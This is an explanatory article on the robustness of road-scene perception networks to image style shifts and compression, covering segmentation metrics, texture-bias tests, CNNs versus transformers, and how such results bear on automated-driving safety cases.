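# Robustness to image style and compression as safety evidence for automated-driving perception

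## Road-scene perception, image shifts and safety cases

Automated vehicles rely on cameras, usually alongside radar or lidar, to locate the road and the people using it. Neural networks trained on example images interpret the camera images, and their accuracy can fall when these look different from the training images. A style shift changes colour, texture or rendering but keeps the objects and their layout, for instance when the same street appears once as a photograph and once in the look of a computer game. Compression saves storage or bandwidth by discarding image detail, and can leave artefacts such as visible block edges. Researchers test for the effects of both by altering a set of test images and scoring the network again.

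Papers commonly report that perception networks keep most of their accuracy on altered images. *OASIS* (Wan, Park and Seok, 2026) modelled a camera that compresses its own pictures about sixfold before sending them to the car's processor, and reported that tracking, object detection, lane detection and the identification of drivable road lost at most 1.5% of their performance. Some papers draw a safety conclusion from such results. *SegFormer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that its segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, coped better than earlier ones with artificially corrupted street images, and described it as "therefore being suitable for safety-critical applications". To judge that conclusion, a safety engineer needs to know what the score counts, how the test images relate to the ones the car will process, and what the vehicle does when the network is wrong.

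### What the network puts out, and how researchers score it

A perception component turns sensor data into a description of the scene. An object detector returns boxes around cars and people. Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, person or car to every pixel. In *Encoder-Decoder with Atrous Separable Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2018) count it among the fundamental topics of computer vision.

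Vehicles use that map of labels in different ways. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an open-source simulator of urban driving, describes a simple arrangement. A segmentation network sorted pixels into road, sidewalk, lane marking, dynamic object and miscellaneous static. The driving system estimated its lane from the road and lane-marking pixels and built an obstacle mask meant to cover pedestrians, vehicles and other hazards. A rule-based planner then switched between a handful of states, one of which was to stop for a hazard. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, this planner gets no signal to stop for them. Vehicles with several kinds of sensor may catch the mistake elsewhere, which is one reason the same network error can matter much more in one car than in another.

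The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For a single class, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, give the formula

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number in the class that it misses. Each is counted over the whole test set. The mIoU is the average IoU over the classes.

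In a small invented test set, 10,000 pixels show people. The network labels 8,000 of them correctly, misses 2,000, and labels another 1,000 pixels as people where there are none. The IoU for "person" is 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,000 + 2,000), or 72.7%. The only effect of compressing the images is that the network now misses a child mostly hidden behind a parked car, with 150 pixels visible. True positives fall to 7,850, misses rise to 2,150, and the IoU becomes 7,850 / 11,000, or 71.4%. Averaged over 19 classes, with the other 18 almost unchanged, the mIoU drops by about 0.07 of a percentage point. In a test set of realistic size, with millions of person pixels, the change would be too small to notice.

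Cordts and colleagues acknowledge that IoU has this bias towards objects covering a large image area, and they added a second score that gives more weight to the pixels of small objects. In one check, they halved the resolution of the correct label maps, scaled them back up and scored them as if a network had produced them. The ordinary IoU hardly changed, while the size-weighted score clearly fell. The phrase "most of its accuracy" in the opening question nearly always refers to the ordinary score.

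Their dataset, Cityscapes, is the standard real-world test in this field. It contains 5,000 finely labelled and 20,000 coarsely labelled street images from 50 cities, most of them in Germany. Its 19 evaluation classes are the ones in the example above.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Much of the research on image shifts compares two families of network. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small window, often three by three, and the next layer does the same with the first layer's results. The part of the image that a value in the network depends on is called its receptive field. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) explains that the receptive field grows with every layer but stays centred on the same pixel.

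Segmentation needs context, since a grey patch may be road or wall depending on what surrounds it, so designers have looked for ways to widen the field. DeepLabV3+, the network that Chen and colleagues proposed and a frequent representative of the CNNs in later comparisons, does it with atrous convolution. The filter reads the image at spaced-out positions:

y[i] = Σₖ x[i + r·k] w[k]

In this formula, x is the input, w holds the filter's weights, k runs over the filter's positions and r sets the spacing. With r = 1, this is ordinary convolution. With r = 2, a three-by-three filter spans five by five pixels but still has nine weights.

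The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a learned code for its position. Its self-attention layers then compute how much weight each patch should give every other patch, and mix in their contents accordingly. A patch at the left edge of the image can therefore draw on one at the right edge in the first layer. The vision transformer has to learn most spatial relations from data, whereas a CNN has the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together built into all its layers.

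When trained only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of similar size unless the training included strong safeguards against overfitting. They matched or overtook the CNNs after training on 14 million to 300 million images. If a transformer beats a CNN on altered pictures, the reason may be its architecture or the larger number of images it was trained on beforehand, so a fair test has to hold one of the two fixed.

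CNNs and transformers have also become more alike. SegFormer, the segmentation transformer usually compared with DeepLabV3+, begins with small overlapping patches, produces features at four resolutions as a CNN does, and contains a three-by-three convolution in each of its blocks. Even so, the two networks draw on different areas of a street image. Xie and colleagues measured which pixels influence a given output, averaging over 100 Cityscapes images. In DeepLabV3+, the influential region stayed fairly small even at the deepest stage of the encoder. SegFormer's early stages behaved much like convolutions, but its last stage drew on pixels far across the image. Texture reliance, the degree to which a network depends on local surface patterns, is a separate property from the size of this region and needs its own tests.

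### Why developers use synthetic images

The main reason is that real images take so long to label. Annotating and checking one Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half on average. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) reduced this work by using images from a commercial video game, Grand Theft Auto V. They placed software between the game and the graphics hardware to record which 3D shape, surface texture and shading program had drawn each pixel. Once an annotator had labelled a patch as, say, sidewalk, the software could apply that label to every other patch drawn from the same combination, in that image and all the others. The resulting dataset, GTA5, has about 25,000 labelled images and took 49 hours to annotate. Richter and colleagues estimated that labelling the same images by hand would have taken at least 12 person-years.

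Simulators supply labels without any annotator. CARLA has a "pseudo-sensor" that returns the correct class for every pixel along with the camera image, and its users can set the weather, sun position and traffic. It also allows tests that would be too dangerous to run on a street, such as the CARLA paper's example of a child running into the road ahead of the car. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes CARLA as a standard platform for developing and benchmarking driving algorithms.

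Adding game images to real training data can improve accuracy. Richter and colleagues found that networks trained on their game images and a third of CamVid, a small set of real street scenes, outperformed networks trained on all of CamVid. Networks trained on synthetic images instead of real ones are less accurate on real images, and this loss of accuracy is called the synthetic-to-real gap. Style accounts for only part of it. GTA5 is set in an invented Californian city whose streets, vehicles and road furniture differ from those of a German town, so moving a network from GTA5 to Cityscapes changes the content of the images as well as their look. An experiment that changes only the rendering therefore measures something narrower than the gap, and quoting either figure as the other would mislead a safety engineer.

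### Where compression enters

*AdaptAV* (2026) estimates that a single Full HD camera running at 30 frames per second produces about 1.4 gigabits of uncompressed video per second. For a car with eight cameras, Wan and colleagues put the traffic between the cameras and the central processor at more than 10 gigabits per second. Developers compress video at several points, and the choice of point determines whether the network receives images degraded by compression during training, while driving, or not at all.

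Test fleets record on the order of exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of video, which must be kept for more than ten years. *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks* (Sakthi, Kerofsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that lossless compression does not shrink this archive enough. The video is therefore stored with lossy compression, which cannot restore the original exactly. As a result, the network is trained on degraded images, although it generally receives uncompressed ones in the finished car.

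*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the common recommendation to compress training, validation and test data consistently, to avoid a shift between them. This is less safe if the car's cameras deliver raw images, because the compressed test set then differs from what the detector receives on the road, and a good score doesn't show how well it handles raw images. Sakthi and colleagues came closer to actual use by training a detector on compressed images and testing it on the originals.

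On links inside the vehicle, by contrast, the driving system acts on the compressed image. Today's usual pipeline may include an encoding chip between the sensor and the processor. Wan and colleagues argue that the common video format H.264 is too slow and uses too much energy for this, and they propose simpler compression in the sensor itself, with a controller that adjusts its strength from frame to frame. Because true labels aren't available on the road, the controller adjusts compression based on the network's own confidence. In their check, this confidence tracked detection precision very closely, but the check used everyday photographs from a general-purpose dataset, not driving scenes.

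Cars may also send video to outside computers. AdaptAV uploads H.264 video to a cloud service that helps adapt the car's vision models. In *Robust Deep Neural Object Detection and Segmentation for Automotive Driving Scenario*, Fischer, Blum and colleagues (2021) consider cars that stream video to a nearby computing platform, where neural networks detect hazards and warn other vehicles. Such networks have commonly been trained only on uncompressed images. In one of their examples, the network failed to detect the small objects in a heavily compressed street scene.

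In remote assistance, a human operator watches the vehicle's cameras over a mobile network and steps in when the automation is stuck. Donnelly, Anderson and colleagues (2026) write in *SEG-JPEG* that recent trials typically need at least 20 megabits per second for this. When they cut an H.264 stream to 500 kilobits per second over a weak 4G connection, the picture tore and broke into blocks once the vehicle moved, and became unusable. They warn that an operator could fail to notice a pedestrian. A segmentation network's mIoU on compressed images is not evidence about that risk, because a person has to interpret the video.

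Engineers also compress the network itself, rather than the image, by deleting weights or storing them with fewer bits so that the model fits the car's computer. "Quantisation" can mean rounding either the numbers that encode an image or the weights of a model. A network that tolerates compressed images may lose that tolerance after its own compression, and only retesting it would show whether it has.

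### Safety cases and the operational design domain

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each of its claims rests on narrower claims or directly on assurance evidence, which is a test result, analysis or record that supports that particular claim. The stated use includes an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the driving system is meant to work.

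A campus shuttle bus might have an ODD limited to a fixed two-kilometre route, in daylight, without snow, at up to 20 km/h. The top claim in its safety case would be that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route, and one supporting claim would be that it stops at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier analysis that derives from such a rule the requirement that the perception component place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their actual position. Evidence that the shuttle meets this requirement might be a test record from the crossings on the route, with people at various distances, in images compressed exactly as the shuttle's camera link compresses them.

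An mIoU on compressed Cityscapes images would match much less closely, because it does not measure position in centimetres and the images come from other streets and possibly other conditions. The Cityscapes team deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Even within their fair-weather recordings, a network scored 3.8 percentage points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, which the team attributed to softer light under cloudy skies. If light alone can change the score that much, an ODD that is specified only as "daylight" includes conditions in which performance could differ considerably.

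The safety case also has to distinguish errors that the score treats alike. Salay and colleagues note that failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while the same failure far away may be harmless. They describe errors as patterns over a stretch of driving, such as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. A score that pools pixels from separate images cannot show whether a bad frame was isolated or part of a longer run.

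A safety case is the developer's own argument that a system is safe. It differs from type approval, which is an authority's decision that a vehicle model meets the legal requirements for sale or use, and from certification, which is a statement, usually by an independent body, that a product or process conforms to a standard. Some standards and regulations ask for a safety case, and an authority may read it before deciding on approval, but it does not authorize anyone to drive the vehicle. Approval also does not correct flaws in the argument, so a vehicle can hold every certificate it needs even if the claim about its cameras rests on a test of the wrong images.

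## How texture reliance is measured

A network that recognises a road by the grain of its asphalt should lose more accuracy under a style shift or heavy compression than one that relies on the road's outline, so measuring texture reliance looks useful to a safety engineer. Researchers measure it by altering test images. They give an object the texture of a different object, separate shape and texture into different images, or weaken one of the two and see how far accuracy falls. Most report the result as a "shape bias" or "texture bias", and the same network can show either, depending on the test.

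### Cue conflict

The best-known test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The usual account at the time was that a CNN combines edges into parts and parts into whole objects. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues reduced photographs to black silhouettes or line drawings, which CNNs recognised much less well than people did. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so either the missing texture or the unfamiliar look of the images could explain the gap.

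The researchers therefore made images that look closer to photographs and contain contradictory evidence. They started from 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, in 16 everyday categories. The four networks under test classified all of these correctly. A style-transfer algorithm then repainted the objects with the textures, which gave 1,280 images, among them a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. For the networks, the researchers translated ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories. The score is

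shape-bias score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture category. If a network's answers match the shape category for 110 of 1,000 images, the texture category for 390 and neither for 500, its score is 110 / (110 + 390), or 0.22.

People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that counted. ResNet-50, a CNN used as the encoder in some versions of DeepLabV3+, chose it in 22.1%. The other three CNNs ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

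The researchers traced the preference for texture to the training data. A modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the unmodified network. Small patches are therefore often enough to classify these photographs, so training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn whole shapes. When the researchers retrained the unmodified ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for identifying objects, its shape-bias score rose from 22% to 81%.

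### Cue decomposition

Cue conflict was designed for classifying pictures of a single object, not for segmenting street scenes. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that works for both tasks. The test uses two versions of each image, one that keeps the shapes and one that keeps the textures, and scores the network on each. Both versions can be made without a neural network.

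The shape version comes from edge-enhancing diffusion. Ordinary blurring spreads colour equally in all directions and so softens outlines along with everything else. Edge-enhancing diffusion spreads colour freely along an edge but only slowly across it. In mathematical terms, the image u changes over time according to

∂u/∂t = ∇·(D ∇u)

where D sets how fast colour spreads in each direction. Along an edge the rate is 1. Across the edge it is

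g = 1 / √(1 + |∇u_σ|² / κ²)

Here |∇u_σ| is the steepness of the colour change, measured on a slightly blurred copy of the image so that noise doesn't count as an edge, and κ is a contrast threshold. In flat areas g is close to 1, and the method behaves like ordinary blurring. Where |∇u_σ| is ten times κ, g is about 0.1, so colour spreads across the edge about a tenth as fast as along it. Heinert and colleagues repeat this for 5,792 small steps on segmentation images, which blurs fine patterns such as foliage into smooth areas of colour but preserves strong outlines.

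Voronoi patch shuffling produces the texture version. It scatters random points over the image, 32 by default, and assigns every pixel to the nearest point, which divides the image into irregular polygons. It then fills each polygon with a piece of the same shape cut from a random place in the image. For segmentation, it rearranges the label map in the same way, so every pixel still has a correct label. The resulting image contains fragments of road, sky and car in a meaningless arrangement, with their textures intact.

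Let Q_S be the network's mIoU on the diffused images and Q_T its mIoU on the shuffled ones. (One sentence in the paper swaps the names of the two sets, but its results use them as here.) The score is

shape-bias score = (Q_S / S) / (Q_S / S + Q_T / T)

The constants S and T are the average mIoUs of a collection of networks on the two sets of images, and they correct for any difference in difficulty between the sets. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues, 2025) gives S = 25.99 and T = 36.43 for Cityscapes, averaged over 22 segmentation networks.

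For example, a hypothetical network might have a shape mIoU of 20 and a texture mIoU of 40. Dividing these by the constants gives 20 / 25.99 = 0.770 and 40 / 36.43 = 1.098. The score is 0.770 / (0.770 + 1.098), or about 0.41.

A score above 0.5 means that a network's shape mIoU is higher, relative to its texture mIoU, than is typical of the collection. Heinert and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network is biased more towards shape than texture, but the score also depends on which networks are in the collection. If adding networks that cope well with diffused images raised S to 35 and left T unchanged, the invented network's score would fall from 0.41 to 0.34 with no change to the network itself. For PASCAL Context, a dataset of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes, Hamscher and colleagues set the constants differently. They trained networks directly on diffused or shuffled images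 and used the mIoUs those networks reached, 38.38 and 35.11. A score of 0.5 on PASCAL Context is therefore measured against a different reference from a score of 0.5 on Cityscapes.

The score also doesn't show how well the network performs. mIoUs of 10 on the diffused images and 20 on the shuffled ones give the same score, 0.41, as mIoUs of 20 and 40. Anyone using the score as evidence should therefore also ask for Q_S and Q_T.

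Heinert and colleagues tested whether the method agrees with cue conflict by applying both to 43 image classifiers. The two tests ranked the networks in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.905, where 1 would mean the same order. This agreement depends heavily on how the texture images are made. Replacing the Voronoi polygons with a plain square grid reduced the correlation to 0.268, and a grid turned by 45 degrees made it negative. The researchers chose Voronoi polygons after comparing such alternatives partly on their agreement with cue conflict, so the 0.905 is weaker support than if they had fixed the method in advance. Accuracy on the diffused images alone, without the texture test, matched the cue-conflict ranking slightly better, at 0.925.

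Tests that rank networks similarly can still classify a particular network differently. A large ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, scored 0.563 on cue decomposition and 0.348 on cue conflict, so it counts as shape-biased on the first test and texture-biased on the second.

### Controlled suppression

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject making cues compete, because a network may follow the more conspicuous cue in an artificial image without depending on it in a normal one. They also object to the design of Geirhos and colleagues' test. The transferred "texture" includes colours and bits of outline and covers the background as well as the object, so the images contain more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

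One test weakens one cue at a time and divides the remaining accuracy by the accuracy on the original images. Cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts global shape. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of a part. A bilateral filter weakens texture by smoothing surfaces while largely sparing edges, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. The test used 800 images in 16 categories. Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any image and choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

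| | Global shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
| Vision transformer | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

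The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but 28% when local shape was broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that the cue-conflict test had wrongly counted this as reliance on texture. Better training greatly reduced the reliance on local shape without changing the architecture, and brought ResNet-50 close to the standard vision transformer. CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, came closest to people.

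The comparison between columns has a weakness, because a network will seem to depend more on whichever cue the experimenter removes more thoroughly. Burgert and colleagues measured the images and found that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture signal, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape signal. They acknowledge that their filters reduce a cue without eliminating it, and they report similar patterns with alternative filters.

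Heinert and colleagues found the opposite for ResNet-50. The network kept about 25% of its original accuracy after their diffusion, which ran for 16,384 steps on these images, compared with 85% after Voronoi shuffling and 77% after shuffling of an 8 × 8 square grid. The strength of the texture filter may explain why the diffusion did so much more damage than the bilateral filter, but it can't explain the shuffling results, since an 8 × 8 grid breaks up the layout more finely than a 6 × 6 one. The two studies also used different images and training runs, and Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5, although they found nearly the same pattern using the top answer. Testing the same copy of ResNet-50 on both sets of images would be a good way to find out which of these differences matters.

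Burgert and colleagues also applied their test beyond everyday photographs. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, perhaps because classes such as fields have a characteristic surface but no characteristic outline. Road and vegetation in street scenes are somewhat similar in this respect. A finding that ImageNet classifiers do or do not rely on texture is therefore a poor guide to a road-scene network, which needs to be tested on road scenes.

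### Whether people can recognise the cues

A test of shape against texture only makes sense if people can recognise both in the images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked this with 88 people, who named the shape or the texture in randomly chosen images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree no more often than by chance. For the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, which means people often disagreed about what the texture was.

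With all of ImageNet's labels available, CNNs on average assigned the shape category to 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture category to 21%. About three quarters of their answers matched neither, and the shape-bias score excludes these. Restricting the labels to the test's own categories raises the figures to 20% and 30%, but partly because a network's second or third prediction can then count as its answer.

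Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten are categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten are categories that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each test image shows only one kind of cue. Human agreement on these images was 0.98 for shape and 0.79 for texture.

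The new score is one divided by the correct label's position in the network's full ranking, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. A separate preference score divides one sensitivity by the sum of the two. ResNet-50's preference score for texture was 0.49, almost even, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

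Reporting the two sensitivities separately matters when developers quantise a network. Kim and colleagues quantised several ResNets from 32 bits down to 2. The cue-conflict score showed a growing preference for shape, but on REFINED-BIAS, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell. A developer who looked only at the cue-conflict score could have mistaken this loss of sensitivity for an improvement.

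REFINED-BIAS takes its shape images and texture images from different categories, so a preference of 0.49 means that ResNet-50 recognises clean images of objects such as clocks about as well as patches of textures such as coral. The score doesn't show which cue the network would follow if both were present in one object, which was the original question. The researchers also validated their benchmark partly by checking that training methods expected to favour shape did raise the shape preference. This check is reasonable, but it assumes those expectations are correct, so it can't independently confirm them.

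### Visual anagrams

A network could pass many shape tests by detecting local shapes such as a cat's ear, so none of these scores shows that it recognises the arrangement of a whole object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by using the same 16 square patches to make two pictures, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image generator produces both pictures at once. At every step, it calculates a correction for each arrangement, moves the patches back to a common order and combines the two corrections.

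The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the network names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed in 1 of 81 pairs, or about 1.2%. Unlike the cue-conflict ratio, this score can't rise just because a network loses sensitivity to texture.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks. ResNet-50 solved 16.7% of the pairs, and a standard vision transformer trained on labelled images solved 23.6%. A transformer of the same size, trained by the SigLIP method to match images with captions, solved 77.8%, although the two transformers had about the same ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The highest scores approached human performance.

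The networks restricted to small patches scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so clues at the seams between patches are unlikely to be enough to solve the pairs. The researchers also blocked some of the connections inside DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that solved 61.1% of the pairs. Performance collapsed when each patch in the middle layers could draw only on patches one or two steps away, but changed little when each could draw only on patches further away.

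Across all the networks, the configural score and the cue-conflict score correlated at 0.64, so either one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted images greatly raises the cue-conflict score but made little or no difference to performance on the anagrams. The anagrams are themselves artificial, as Doshi and colleagues point out, and cover only the arrangements that the image generator can produce. They also test single objects, whereas a driving system often has to recognise a pedestrian who is half hidden.

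### Which of the 2018 conclusions survive

As originally observed, older ImageNet-trained CNNs classify cue-conflict images by texture far more often than by shape. Heinert and colleagues obtained the same result, with a score of 0.165 for their ResNet-50. People still differ from these networks, although the silhouette icons may have inflated the human figure of 95.9%. In Burgert and colleagues' test, which used no icons, people kept 76% of their accuracy when local shape was broken up, while the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%.

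Further results support the conclusion that training matters more than convolution itself. A better training recipe more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 kept in that condition, and two transformers of the same size differed greatly on the anagrams. Architecture probably still matters somewhat, since EfficientNet remained as dependent on local shape as the basic ResNet-50.

The claim that CNNs in general are biased towards texture is too broad, because the result depends on the images, the filter strength and the formula used to calculate the bias. It is more defensible to say that many CNNs rely heavily on small-scale detail, which some researchers call texture and others local shape. The name may not matter much for compression, since coding artefacts can damage small contours as well as surface patterns. The weakest part of the 2018 interpretation is the idea that a network with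 a high shape-bias score has learned to recognise whole objects. Doshi and colleagues' results directly contradict this idea, and a developer who wants to claim this ability in a safety case would need to test whether the network uses the arrangement of an object's parts.

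## How far road-scene networks depend on texture

A network could recognise many street surfaces, such as asphalt, brick and foliage, without their outlines. To find out how much segmentation networks depend on texture, Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Texture Bias of Deep Neural Networks via Edge Enhancing Diffusion*, smoothed it out of Cityscapes images and measured how far the mIoU fell. They applied the diffusion filter that cue decomposition later used to extract shape, and compared a CNN, DeepLabV3+, with a transformer, SegFormer-B1.

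### Smoothing away the texture

The researchers trained all the networks from random weights, because pretraining on ImageNet could have introduced biases learned from photographs of single objects. They trained three copies for each condition on 2,975 street images, tested them on 500 others and averaged the results. They scored only the 14 classes that Cityscapes shares with the CARLA simulator, so their mIoUs are not directly comparable with the usual 19-class figures.

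The filter ran for 5,792 steps at two settings. Both settings smooth the inside of objects about equally, but the mild one preserves outlines better.

| Network | Training images | mIoU on originals | Mild diffusion | Strong diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | Original | 72.59 | 19.54 | 9.55 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Mildly diffused | 57.92 | 56.59 | 50.98 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Mixture | 70.15 | 54.45 | 47.22 |
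| SegFormer-B1 | Original | 63.52 | 39.27 | 26.51 |
| SegFormer-B1 | Mildly diffused | 52.76 | 52.90 | 50.19 |

After ordinary training, DeepLabV3+ kept 27% of its mIoU under mild diffusion and SegFormer kept 62%. SegFormer started nine points lower, which the researchers attribute to a training set too small for a transformer. Because it had fewer points to lose, comparing the share each network kept is fairer than comparing the points lost. Under strong diffusion, DeepLabV3+ fell from 74.03 to 8.50 according to the paper's text, which differs slightly from its table.

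The 53-point fall for DeepLabV3+ could mean that diffusion erased information the network needed, or that the network couldn't use the information that remained. Results from networks trained on diffused images help to separate the two. After training on such images, DeepLabV3+ scored 56.59 on mildly diffused ones, so the filter itself accounts for roughly 16 of the 53 points. The other 37 come from training on ordinary images, which left the network unable to use the remaining shapes and colours. For SegFormer, the same calculation gives about 11 points for the filter and 14 for the training.

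The CNN even outperformed the transformer when both were trained and tested on diffused images. The CNN can evidently segment a street by shape and colour, but ordinary training doesn't make it do so. Changing this takes little extra training. In the mixture shown in the table, 80% of the training images were originals and the other 20% came from four versions of the filter. With that mixture, DeepLabV3+ lost 2.4 points on normal images and gained 35 on mildly diffused ones.

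In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of diffusion steps used to smooth the training images. Networks tolerated any amount of smoothing up to the level they had trained on, but beyond it their accuracy fell as smoothing increased. A developer who trains on moderately smoothed images therefore can't assume that the network will handle heavily smoothed ones.

### The transfer to CARLA

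Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues found that training a network to ignore texture made it perform worse on a different dataset. If texture misled the network when it moved between datasets, this training should have helped. DeepLabV3+ trained on original Cityscapes images reached an mIoU of 48.89 on images from CARLA. Training on mildly diffused Cityscapes images reduced this to 32.53, and training on strongly diffused ones reduced it to 24.49.

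Part of the fall reflects a weaker network, because training on diffused images also lowers the score on Cityscapes. But transfer also got worse: the network trained on originals kept 67% of its Cityscapes score when tested on CARLA, while the one trained on mildly diffused images kept 56%. Mixed training lowered the Cityscapes score only slightly, but it lowered the CARLA score to 44.45. Networks trained on original CARLA images scored 19.45 on Cityscapes, and those trained on strongly diffused CARLA images scored 10.61.

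The researchers explain the result by a difference in shape. Objects in CARLA are noticeably more angular than real ones, so a network that has learned to use only shape depends entirely on a cue that also changes between the datasets. But texture learned on Cityscapes seems to remain useful on CARLA. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers based it on looking at the images and didn't run an experiment that changed only the shapes. Alternatively, diffusion may have blurred the outlines in the training images, so that the networks learned poorer versions of the shapes. Rendering the same CARLA streets with more detailed 3D models would be one way to tell these explanations apart.

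Whichever is right, a developer can't use a network's low reliance on texture as evidence that it will work on a new kind of image, because the new images may differ in the cue the network relies on instead.

### People, traffic lights and signs

The average also hides large differences between classes. Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues compared, class by class, the results in the strong setting of a DeepLabV3+ trained on original images and one trained on diffused images.

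| Class | Trained and tested on originals | Trained and tested on diffused images | Trained on diffused images, tested on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 97.42 | 90.10 | 92.72 |
| Car | 93.56 | 78.75 | 81.79 |
| Person | 82.16 | 55.07 | 56.15 |
| Traffic sign | 74.25 | 38.31 | 41.96 |
| Traffic light | 62.61 | 23.95 | 22.98 |

The network trained on diffused images lost about 7 points of IoU on road, but 27 on people, 36 on traffic signs and 39 on traffic lights. Giving it normal images again hardly helped, as it still scored 26 points lower on people than the network trained on normal images.

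The cause is probably damaged outlines as much as missing texture. Strong diffusion can merge a small object with its background, and the researchers found that the two networks differed most on objects whose borders had become faint. The figures show that using strong diffusion to reduce reliance on texture lowers performance, mostly on classes a car has to stop for. Because diffusion also damages outlines, the figures don't show how much an ordinary network uses texture to find a pedestrian.

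### Twenty-two networks compared

Two architectures are a small sample. In 2025, Heinert and colleagues applied their cue-decomposition test to 22 networks already trained on Cityscapes, this time with all 19 classes. The table groups their results. "Robustness" is the share of its mIoU that a network kept under image corruption, averaged over five kinds of corruption and their strengths.

| Networks | Shape-bias score | Shape mIoU | Texture mIoU | Robustness |
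|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETR, transformer (3) | 0.630–0.653 | 39.1–48.0 | 29.1–36.6 | 0.527–0.537 |
| SegFormer, transformer (3) | 0.513–0.579 | 30.9–39.2 | 35.9–44.0 | 0.445–0.562 |
| Mask2Former with Swin transformer (2) | 0.562–0.571 | 39.7–41.0 | 41.9–44.7 | 0.567–0.588 |
| Mask2Former with ResNet (2) | 0.480–0.488 | 20.6–21.1 | 30.3–32.1 | 0.414–0.420 |
| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet (3) | 0.414–0.426 | 17.7–19.6 | 34.6–37.1 | 0.392–0.431 |
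| Other networks with convolutional backbones (9) | 0.346–0.461 | 15.4–20.9 | 28.3–41.7 | 0.378–0.426 |

All eight networks with a transformer backbone (the part that extracts features from the image) scored above 0.5, and the other 14 scored below it. The difference comes almost entirely from the shape images. The lowest-scoring transformer network reached an mIoU of 30.9 on these, compared with 21.1 for the best of the other networks. On the texture images the two groups overlap, and a Swin transformer scored highest. In this benchmark, transformers are about as good as CNNs at recognising texture and much better without it, so it is imprecise to say only that they rely less on texture.

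Attention outside the backbone doesn't seem to be enough. Mask2Former uses a transformer decoder to turn the extracted features into labels, and DNL, another of the networks, adds a self-attention block to a ResNet. Both stayed below 0.5 with ResNet backbones.

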